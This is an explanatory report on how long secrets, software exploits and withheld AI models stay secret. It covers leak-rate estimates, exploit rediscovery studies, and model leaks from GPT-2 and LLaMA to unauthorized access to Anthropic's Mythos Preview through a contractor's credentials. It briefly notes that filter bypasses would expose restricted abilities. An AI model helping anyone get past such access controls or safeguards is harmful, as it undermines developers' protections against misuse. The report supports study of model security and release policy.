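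It is unclear whether code from the Israeli spyware company NSO Group has leaked. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged an NSO employee with copying its code and trying to sell it for $50 million, but the would-be buyer had reported him to the company. In 2024 Google found that Russian state hackers had used an exploit closely resembling one of NSO's, but could not tell how they had got it.

These clean records are weaker evidence of good security than they seem. Nobody has published the British or Israeli agencies' stockpiles, so a security company that found a stolen copy would have nothing to compare it with. An agency that discovered a loss would also have good reason to keep it from the public, as the NSA did.

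### How soon others used the exploits

| Holder and capability | Holding time | Route | Time from leak to mass use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's Flash exploits | Unknown | Intrusion | About 2 days |
| NSA's EternalBlue | About 5 years at most | Unknown | 4 weeks from publication, possibly years from the theft |
| NSA-linked tools used by Buckeye | Unknown, ended by March 2016 | Probably recovery from observed use | Over a year, and only after the Shadow Brokers' publication |
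| NSA exploit copied by APT31 | About 1 year | Recovery from observed use or intrusion | No known mass use |
| CIA's Vault 7 files | Varied, ended April 2016 | Insider | No known mass use |
| Trenchant's eight components | Varied, sold from April 2022 | Insider | None confirmed |
| Coruna (holder unconfirmed) | Under 2 years for the final version | Unknown | Under 2 years |

When somebody published working exploits, mass use began within days or weeks. People who obtained exploits privately used them much more sparingly, probably because every attack risked revealing the exploit to its target. Coruna reached ordinary criminals after Apple had fixed the flaws it exploited, when it was worth less to spies. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could likewise keep them private for a long time, and the developer might see no sudden wave of attacks to warn it of the theft.

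After the NSA warned Microsoft about EternalBlue, Microsoft could release a fix that made the exploit useless on every computer that installed the fix. AI developers have no equivalent remedy for a stolen model, because no software update can disable the copy. They can only help others repair the particular weaknesses that the model is likely to find.

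## The first measurements of how long secrets last, 2015 to 2017

While exploits were leaking from government and company stockpiles, several researchers tried to measure how long secrets last. Their results range from about one chance in a million to more than one in five, mostly because some measured the risk that one person betrays a secret and others measured the risk that two people find the same software flaw.

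### Is the half-life of secrets falling?

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had served on a presidential panel reviewing surveillance, argued in 2015 that secrets were coming out faster. In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, published by Just Security, he wrote that intelligence agencies might once have kept a secret for 25 years or more, and asked what would follow if important secrets often came out within months or a few years.

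One of his reasons was that leakers no longer need a newspaper. The *New York Times* held back a story about warrantless wiretaps from before the 2004 election until December 2005, but WikiLeaks can post files without any editor's approval. Outsiders can also work out secret activities from small clues, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

Swire also thought that agencies now depend on technicians who dislike secrecy. None of the intelligence officials he spoke to considered Edward Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90% of its employees would call him one. Finally, the agencies had changed how they spy. During the Cold War they mostly listened from outside Soviet territory, often with help from a few trusted telephone companies. They now break into the same phones and programs that ordinary citizens use, which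 risks detection and gives insiders a reason to object.

These reasons are plausible, but Swire offered examples rather than data. His figure of 25 years matches the rule for when agencies must normally declassify documents, which shows how long the government meant to keep its secrets, not how long it kept them. He also noted that Cold War spies leaked to the other side and not to the public. If so, the time until a secret appears in the news could have fallen even if the leak rate did not change, because leaks that once reached only a rival now reach everyone. Measured by when it appeared in the news, Theodore Hall's betrayal of the plutonium bomb would count as a secret that lasted about 50 years.

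### A leak rate per person

The conspiracy model that Grimes published in January 2016 starts from the number of people who know a secret. Suppose that N people know it and that each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so follows the same formula as for several holders:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes used φ as the yearly rate of exposure. Putting it in place of r in the constant-rate formula gives the chance of exposure within t years:

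L = 1 − exp(−φt)

To estimate p from a real case, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time the exposure happened. That makes exp(−φt) equal to 1/2, so φ = ln 2 / t. For PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Snowden revealed, Grimes took t as 6 years and N as 30,000, the entire staff of the NSA. The calculation is then

φ = 0.693 / 6 = 0.1155

(1 − p)^30,000 = 1 − 0.1155 = 0.8845

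p = 1 − 0.8845^(1/30,000) = 4.09 × 10^−6

This is about four chances in a million per person per year. Grimes did the same for two other scandals. In the Tuskegee experiment, the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin became available. In the second, the FBI's laboratory ignored years of warnings from one of its scientists that its forensic tests were unsound.

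| Case | People (N) | Years (t) | Yearly chance per person (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^−6 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^−6 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^−4 |

At the lowest of these rates, a secret that about 2,500 people know has a 5% chance of coming out within five years. If only about 1,250 people know it, the chance reaches 5% after ten years.

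Grimes's March 2016 correction does not change these fits, because they assume a constant number of people. It does fix an impossible result for groups whose members gradually die. In the original version, the chance that a group of 5,000 had been exposed rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again.

A smaller flaw remains in Grimes's model, which uses φ, a probability, as a rate. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, even a secret shared by millions lasts a year on average in the model. Grimes calculated that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would be 95% certain to be exposed within 3.7 years. A rate that kept growing with the number of people would give 1.8 years. For groups of a few thousand, the difference is negligible.

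Critics had more serious complaints about the data. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math*, drawing on an article by Martin Robbins, objected that three cases form no recognisable pattern and that Grimes appeared to have guessed how many people were involved. It also compared his omission of unexposed conspiracies to believing that all toupees look bad because one never notices the good ones. Grimes admitted that using exposed cases might make p too high, but thought his other choices were cautious enough to outweigh this.

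The estimate of p depends heavily on the guesses about N. Grimes deliberately chose high values of N to get a low value of p. If only 1,000 of the NSA's staff had known about PRISM, p would be 1.2 × 10^−4, 30 times higher. The assumption of a one-half chance matters much less. Dividing one exposure by 180,000 person-years gives 5.6 × 10^−6, about a third more than Grimes's figure. The missing cases could easily matter as much as N. If nine other similar programmes had stayed secret for as long as PRISM did, the rate would be a tenth as high.

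The three scandals also differ from most withheld capabilities because in each an insider wanted the public to know about wrongdoing. Someone who sells a bomb design or an exploit has other motives and would rather nobody found out. When Grimes applied the model to COVID-19 conspiracy theories in 2021, he reused his lowest value of p without fitting the model to any new cases.

### Counting known spies

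A count of spies gives a second estimate of the risk per person. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) identified 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences in that period. She included people who defected, died or received immunity before a conviction, if the evidence against them was clear. Most gave secrets to foreign governments, but the list also covers leaks to the press, violations of export controls and theft of trade secrets.

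The denominator is harder to find, because the number of people with security clearances has changed a good deal since 1947. Assuming an average of 3 million, for illustration, the rate over 69 years is

209 ÷ (3,000,000 × 69) = 1.0 × 10^−6

or one offender per million people per year. An average of 2 million would make it 1.5 per million, and 4 million would make it 0.8. Herbig also found that 62 of the offenders had no clearance when they began, though 21 of these worked with an accomplice who had access. Without the 62, the rate for 3 million people falls to 0.7 per million.

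This is at most about a quarter of Grimes's lowest figure. It is certainly too low, because it leaves out spies who haven't been caught. Some spies on the list took decades to find. In 1983 Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, who became a lawyer for several American agencies, but the US government did not make the charges against her public until 2013. Walter Kendall Myers of the State Department and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years before their arrest in 2009. The count also omits foreign citizens such as Klaus Fuchs, outside hackers and people who disclosed something by accident.

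An even bigger problem is that the rate averages over millions of people, most of whom know nothing that a foreign service would work hard to get. For a secret that 1,000 people share, it gives a half-life of about 700 years. But Los Alamos had four known spies within about three years. At one offender per million people per year, the laboratory would have needed more than a million staff to have that many.

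Foreign intelligence services concentrate on people with valuable secrets, or help their agents get access to them. The Cubans told Myers to look for a job that would give him access to classified information. The rate of spying among people with access to an especially valuable capability should therefore be much higher than Herbig's average, though we can't tell from her data how much higher.

Her figures also provide a partial test of Swire's idea. About 2 known offenders a year started betraying secrets between 1947 and 1979, 7 a year in the 1980s and fewer than 3 a year from 1990 to 2015. The last figure will probably grow as more cases come to light, but there is no sign of a steady rise in their number. Swire could still be right, because one person with a portable drive can now take far more than a Cold War spy could photograph.

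### How long hidden exploits last

The RAND study that Clary reviewed, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), avoided the worst problem with Grimes's sample because its list included secrets that had not become public. It used data on 207 exploits from a private group of exploit developers, called BUSBY in the study. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and at least 79 used flaws that were still publicly unknown.

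Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead once somebody publicly disclosed a flaw that it used. They measured lifetimes for the 127 exploits whose status and discovery date were clear. About half were still alive, so their full lifetimes were unknown. To include them, Ablon and Bogart used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still living when a study ends. Whenever an exploit dies, the method multiplies the running chance of survival by the share of exploits under observation that did not die. If one of 50 dies, it multiplies by 49/50. A live exploit stays in the calculation for as long as the researchers observed it.

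A quarter of the exploits had died within 1.51 years of discovery and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. To calculate an average, Ablon and Bogart also had to estimate how much longer the survivors would last. They assumed a constant yearly risk of death and got an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95% interval of 5.39 to 8.84. This equals a rate of 1/6.9, or 0.145 deaths per exploit per year. A constant risk fits most of the data fairly well, but it implies that the first quarter should have taken 2 years to die instead of 1.51, so new exploits were evidently at somewhat higher risk than old ones.

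These figures don't measure how often secrets leak. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because the software changed, and less often because another researcher found the flaw. None thought they had lost an exploit because a customer used it or because of a leak such as the Shadow Brokers', although developers rarely learn what customers do with their work. As with the secret ciphers, the average life of 6.9 years measures only the time until the public found out, and a rival may have known sooner.

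Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictors of a long life. Exploits for open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, lasted about as long as those for closed ones. The group had built nine exploits with flaws bought from outsiders, and the seven of these that died had lasted only 1.4 years on average. This is weak evidence that sellers are poor at keeping secrets, because the average covers only seven exploits and leaves out survivors, which makes it shorter.

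The study's best-known figures are its collision rates, which measure how often outsiders found the group's flaws. Ablon and Bogart reported rates of 5.76% for a year, 0.87% for 90 days and 40% for the full 14 years, all based on the same 207 exploits. For the yearly rate, they divided the period into one-year windows, calculated the share of exploits that died in each, and took the median. They removed dead exploits before each new window began. They calculated the 90-day rate the same way, using 90-day windows. For the 40% rate, they treated the 14 years as a single window, so it is the share of all 207 exploits that had died by the end, including eight that the group disclosed itself.

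The median understates the risk, especially in short windows, because deaths came in clusters and a median isn't affected by how bad the worst windows were. Four 90-day windows at 0.87% add up to only about 3.5% a year, well below the published yearly figure of 5.76%, and with 30-day windows the median was zero. The survival estimate is more useful to someone deciding whether to keep an exploit. At 0.145 deaths a year, the chance of losing one within a year is 1 − exp(−0.145), or 13%, more than twice the published figure. This is partly because the yearly calculation included flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, and others whose status was uncertain.

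### How often two people find the same flaw

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the public records of four software projects for serious flaws that two different parties had reported before a fix was public. Previous estimates of how often this happens had ranged from about 1% to 9%. The paper's first version, in July 2017, put the rate at 15% to 20% a year.

That was too high because they had trusted the labels in the database for Google's Chrome browser. Many of the "duplicates" came from one person reporting a flaw more than once, or from Google's automatic testing system, which feeds junk data to programs to make them crash. Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and in October published a revised rate of 12.7%.

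| Software | Serious flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The low rate for OpenSSL probably reflects poor records. Two groups independently found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but the project credited only one. The other rates are probably too low as well, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out.

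Herr and colleagues disagreed with RAND's figures, particularly the one for 90 days. After three months, other people had also reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with RAND's figure of 0.87%. They attributed most of the gap to the studies measuring different things. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled group had chosen for exploits. Herr's team measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw, whether or not it could be exploited. Bug hunters often use similar automatic tools, which tend to find the same flaws, while exploit developers may search by hand in places those tools miss.

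The data sources also have different weaknesses. The Harvard records are public and cover more than 2,600 flaws, but only in software whose code is largely open. RAND's lifetime estimates come from 127 exploits that one anonymous group supplied, and nobody else can check them.

Over a full year, RAND's survival estimate of 13% is almost the same as Harvard's 12.7%. This is largely a coincidence, because the risk is distributed very differently over time. In the Harvard data, more than 60% of the repeat reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the original and few came after six months, whereas RAND's exploits kept dying for a decade. Harvard measured from the time someone reports a flaw, which is often when several people are searching the same code, until the maker publishes a fix. A stockpiled flaw has no fix, so it stays at risk. RAND's lifetimes are therefore the better guide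 for a holder that plans to keep a flaw for years, and the Harvard rates are better for one that has just found a flaw in a program many others are examining.

### Has AI raised the rate of rediscovery?

Both studies describe a period before AI models could find serious flaws by themselves. Nobody seems to have repeated either one on a similar scale with data from 2026, but maintainers of widely used software have received more duplicate reports of the same flaw. They normally keep a reported flaw secret until a fix is ready, which they call an embargo. In spring 2026, some of them questioned whether embargoes still made sense in an oss-security mailing-list discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). One contributor argued that if an AI tool found a flaw, someone else may find it with the same tool, and if that person is a criminal, attacks will begin before the embargo ends.

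Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. In May Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. ROI AI (2026), a company that reports flaws found with AI, disagreed. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and none had yet been called a duplicate. The company has an interest in saying so, but its result would not be very surprising even at the Harvard rate of 12.7% per report, which gives about a 20% chance of no duplicates in 12 reports.

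A third is well over twice the 2017 average, but it is one developer's impression of one project. It may also include less serious flaws, which had higher duplicate rates even before AI. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, gave Herr and colleagues duplicate rates of 26% to 28% for its second and third levels of severity, compared with 17% for the most serious. AI has probably raised the rate, at least for flaws that current tools find easily, but the available evidence cannot show by how much.

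Different AI tools do not always find the same flaws. PentesterLab (2026) described a test in which Eddie Zhang tried several of them on one unpublished flaw in a program for managing network addresses. An autonomous tool missed it after almost 12 hours, and leading models found it only some of the time. A model running on a local computer found it every time when a simple program took it through the code file by file. One flaw is weak evidence, but it suggests that how people organise a search can matter as much as which model they use.

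People are searching for software flaws more than they used to. The US government's database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). If the yearly risk of a hidden flaw being exposed had also doubled, the average life of 6.9 years that RAND found would fall to about 3.5. This is only an illustration, because many of the extra flaws may be in new code or be ones that no exploit developer would want.

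Attackers do not yet seem to have gained much from the extra discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported a count by the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. But the count covers only published flaws, so it doesn't measure how many hidden ones attackers have also found. Much of the evidence needed to measure rediscovery is still private. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue.

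## AI models held back by their makers, 2019 to 2025

GPT-2 was probably the first language model that a large developer withheld out of fear of misuse. It could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, or to impersonate others online. OpenAI therefore released only a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

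The company knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to limit how many would do so at first while the field discussed what to do.

### GPT-2's staged release, 2019

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. Before then, it let four research institutions study the full model. The staged release gave OpenAI time to watch how people used each version before publishing the next.

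By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size copy. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first withheld the large versions of a similar model, Grover. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of GPT-2 in June and decided not to publish it. The work took some tacit knowledge. He complained in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that many problems with Google's specialised chips were "plainly not documented anywhere", but he solved them by trial and error within months.

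Days after OpenAI's August update, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of a full-size copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had never worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's code and trained the model on computing donated by Google, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most tests their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2. It was the first public copy, released six months after OpenAI withheld the original, but other groups had already replicated GPT-2 privately.

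Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, and that they had shown it was easy. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI had predicted replication and was only trying to gain time. It is unclear whether the extra time was worthwhile. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Misuse was possible, since researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

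In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. This small difference gave OpenAI another reason to release the full model. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed practice before the stakes rose.

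### GPT-3 and the models that matched it, 2020–22

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, which it announced in May 2020. Instead, it ran the model on its own servers and sold access, partly to fund research and partly so that it could cut off customers who abused the model. In September it also licensed the underlying model to Microsoft.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, traces how other developers caught up with GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher overtook it after seven months, but DeepMind published nothing about Gopher for another year, and there is no known leak of it. Researchers outside these companies waited 23 months, until May 2022, when Meta offered approved applicants the weights of OPT-175B, a deliberate replication that scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average. As late as November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody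 could freely download a model that was indisputably better than GPT-3.

No theft seems to have been involved, and Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they did not appear to have mattered. Google's laboratories already had the engineers, data and computers, but they lacked the insight that such a large model would be so useful until they saw GPT-3's published results. Bostrom calls this kind of disclosure an idea hazard. Cottier guessed that if the relevant papers had stayed unpublished, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

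Smaller organisations were short of money and expertise. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. Two years later, Meta spent less on OPT-175B's, about $1.7 million, largely because chips had improved. Meta could also use methods that others had published. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote.

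Image generators spread faster. In April 2022 OpenAI described DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI withheld the weights and filtered users' requests to prevent misuse. The filters worked well, and Casper, Christoffersen and Yew knew of no clear case of anyone using the model to make particularly offensive pictures. But in August the start-up Stability AI released a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, with a filter that users could turn off.

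Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible, because it had shown that such a model was possible and published much of its method. They concede that someone would probably have built generators of offensive images eventually, but not so soon. OpenAI's contribution is hard to isolate, because Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited DALL-E 2 as one of several influences, and Stable Diffusion's main designers were building on their own earlier research.

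### Leaked weights, 2022–24

Stability AI always intended to publish Stable Diffusion, and held it back for a few weeks only to test it. More than 10,000 people tried the model, and just over a thousand researchers could download the weights, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Someone put the weights online before the public release on 22 August. Sources differ slightly on the timing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the resulting misuse to 17 August, while Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, puts the leak 12 days after people first got access to the hosted model. The leak therefore gave the public the weights a few days early at most. Nobody has publicly identified the source, but one of the thousand researchers seems the most likely.

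NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and drawing pictures, had a purely commercial reason for secrecy. On 3 October 2022 it launched an image generator, based on Stable Diffusion, that was especially good at anime. Three days later an intruder copied its source code and model weights, which soon appeared on 4chan. NovelAI is not known to have given the weights to any outsider. At the end of November its developer, Anlatan (2022), was still asking GitHub to remove a page with download links, along with 23 copies that other users had made.

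Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered it on research terms. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta approved applicants case by case and forbade commercial use to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". A link for downloading the weights over a file-sharing network appeared on 4chan on 3 March. Meta had trained the models between December and February, so it had held them for about three months at most. An engineer compared the leaked files with the official ones for The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and confirmed that they matched.

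The number of people Meta had approved by then is unknown. Meta later mentioned more than 100,000 requests for access, but many may have come after the leak, and Meta may not have approved them all.

Meta asked websites to remove copies but told reporters that it would continue its open research, as Fortune (2023) noted. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a US Senate letter (2023) how the company had assessed the risk and how many researchers it had approved. They complained that LLaMA would write a message from a fictitious son begging for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. They also argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science, VentureBeat reported, and six weeks after the letter it released a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

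In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of commercial models from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had built on Llama 2 for a few selected customers and marked so that the company could recognise copies. The main training had ended in late September 2023, so the model had stayed private for about four months. Mensch did not demand the file's removal, and jokingly suggested that the user consider crediting Mistral.

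### Two leaks that left the weights in place

OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024 but did not release it, saying it first needed to test the model for harmful uses. It was also developing a product. About 300 artists received early access. On 26 November some of them put a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos through the testers' accounts. They objected that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity. OpenAI suspended early access for everyone after about three hours and released Sora to paying customers two weeks later.

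This was an access leak, and OpenAI could end it because the model ran on its own servers. Meta could not do the same with LLaMA because other people already had copies on their own computers.

In the other case, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, early in 2023, and took details about the design of its technology. The *New York Times*, which learned of the incident from people inside the company and revealed it in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that no customer information was involved and that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. What the hacker did with the details is unknown.

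### Sharing weights and keeping them

| Model | Why its maker held it back | Outsiders with the weights | Holding time | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fear of misuse | At least 4 institutions | At most 6 months from announcement | Rediscovery |
| GPT-3 | Commerce and safety | Microsoft | 7 months from announcement | Rediscovery; no known leak of the weights |
| Stable Diffusion | Testing before release | Just over 1,000 researchers | A few weeks | Probably authorised recipient |
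| NovelAI's image model | Commerce | None known | 3 days from launch | Intrusion |
| LLaMA | Research terms and fear of misuse | Unknown | 1 week from announcement, about 3 months at most | Probably authorised recipient |
| Miqu | Commerce | A few customers | 4 months | Authorised recipient |
| Sora | Safety testing and commerce | None known; about 300 artists had access | 9 months from announcement | Access leak by authorised users |

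Of the four leaks of weights, Miqu's certainly came through an authorised recipient, and those of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA probably did. No theft of the weights of GPT-3, Gopher or DALL-E 2 is publicly known, although GPT-3 had been a target for more than five years by the end of 2025. Solaiman explains that restricting downloads is unreliable because a developer can't watch what approved users do with a file, and researchers tend to share things within their own circles. She still thinks the restriction has some value as a barrier.

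However, some shared models did not leak. GPT-2's research partners had the full model for months without leaking it. OPT-175B is stronger evidence, because Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get access to it. Meta later shared LLaMA on similar terms, and it leaked ten months after OPT-175B's release. Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak, which implies that OPT-175B had not.

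Demand probably explains the difference. OPT-175B was so large that few people could run it, and it was no better than GPT-3, which anyone could pay to use. The second-smallest LLaMA model ran on a single high-end chip, and Meta reported that it beat GPT-3 on many tests. A week after the leak, a programmer published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. If this explanation is right, the number of authorised recipients matters less when outsiders have little use for the file.

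The comparison also makes developers' own servers look safer than they are. Companies that share weights usually care less about secrecy, so their models might have leaked more often anyway. NovelAI, a small company, kept its weights to itself and still lost them within days. The people behind all four known leaks published what they took, but a government that copied GPT-3 in 2021 would have had no reason to publish it.

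### What people did with the leaked models

The clearest documented harm came from Stable Diffusion. 4chan users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with the leaked copy, according to the AI Incident Database. But the official release followed within days, and that release and later open models have caused much greater harm since. The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) analysed 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, mostly of Stable Diffusion and its later rival Flux, that people had made to produce deepfakes of identifiable individuals. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* describes how criminals have also used the model to make images of child sexual abuse, which they have sold.

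People predicted harm from LLaMA far more often than they reported it. When the model leaked, a security researcher warned of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Three months later, the most concrete example in the senators' letter was people using it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. People can rarely tell which model wrote a piece of spam, so some misuse surely went unrecorded. NovelAI lost control of a product it was selling, and hobbyists reportedly mixed its model into many free ones. No serious harm from Miqu is publicly known.

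Newer models soon overtook all of these. Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times the size of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full version. Stable Diffusion's successor came out after three months and LLaMA's after less than five. Less than three months after Miqu leaked, Meta released Llama 3, which was better.

These leaks mattered less with time because, although the leaked models remained as capable as before, they gave their users no advantage once anyone could download something better. That depended on companies such as Meta and Stability AI being willing to publish models of the same kind. If every developer had considered such models too dangerous to publish, a leaked copy would have given its users an advantage for much longer.

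## Frontier models withheld as dangerous in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not intend to offer to the public. About 40 organisations could use the model, but Anthropic kept the weights. A developer that keeps the weights can end unauthorised access by locking the intruders out, but it cannot undo the theft of a copy of the weights. The known leaks of 2026 gave people access to a model or information about one, and none is known to have included a withheld frontier model's weights.

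### Two accidental exposures

Anthropic accidentally revealed that Mythos existed about two weeks before announcing it, when material about the model came out of an unprotected company database, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026). A few days before the announcement, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also leaked. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reported that the code mentioned the unreleased model.

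The Claude Code leak was probably the more useful of the two to competitors, because the code shows how Anthropic gets a language model to carry out long programming tasks. The leak did not let anyone run Mythos, because Claude Code sends its requests to models on Anthropic's servers. A copy of the program does little without an account or a substitute model.

Anthropic could correct both mistakes but could not take back what people had already downloaded. People who follow unreleased models also learned from the mistakes that there was a new one to look for. A company that screens its staff and partners carefully can still make mistakes like these.

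### Mythos Preview and the Discord group

Anthropic withheld Mythos because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On CyberGym, a test of these skills, it scored 17 points higher than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it first needed safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try them on a less risky model.

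Meanwhile, Project Glasswing gave companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft time to find and fix flaws in their own software. Willison thought the risks were credible and the extra time justified the restriction. The Microsoft-led team that had kept quiet about a flaw in DNA screening in 2025 made a similar choice, but it had only one fix to distribute. The Glasswing companies were looking for an unknown number of flaws, so nobody could say in advance how long they would need.

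Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, according to coverage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* explains that they combined information from Mercor with the login credentials of a member who worked as a contractor.

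Bloomberg relied on one anonymous source, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access. The source also said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes, which is much harder to verify. Someone close enough to the group to demonstrate the model had an obvious reason to play down how its members used it, and only Anthropic's records of their requests could confirm or refute the claim.

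Anthropic said it was investigating the report. Its wording suggests that it had not noticed the group during the previous two weeks, although a company might say the same about an incident it already knew of. It is unclear how and when the access ended. In principle, Anthropic could easily cut off the group by canceling the contractor's credentials and moving the model to a new address.

The group got in through an Anthropic contractor and, as far as is known, not through any of the 40 organisations. The leak could therefore have happened even if Anthropic had shared Mythos with none of them. The warning that every additional recipient raises the risk may still hold, but a short list of recipients is not enough to keep a model secret. Developers also have to account for the contractors who help them build and test it.

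Bloomberg also reported that the group had accessed other unreleased Anthropic models. For estimating a leak rate, it is better to count this as one leak than to count each model separately, because the group apparently reached all the models in much the same way, and a single change of credentials might have protected them all.

### Release, suspension and resale in June

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the new model, Fable 5, has safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic was working with the US government on deploying Mythos 5.

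Since the release on 9 June, much of the protection has come from filters instead of a list of approved users. An outsider who can trick Fable 5 into ignoring its safeguards no longer needs a contractor's login to use the dangerous abilities. That would still be an access leak, because Anthropic can close the account and improve the filter. Stolen weights would also be worse here, since filters that run separately on Anthropic's servers would not come with the file.

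On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government issued an order on foreign nationals' use of the models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then partly restored them about two weeks later. The order resembles a long-standing rule in US export law that treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States.

The suspension was not a leak, but it showed that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from people already using it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a developer can enforce a rule about users' nationality only as reliably as it can identify them. Such a rule would probably not have stopped the Discord group, whose members used a contractor's credentials.

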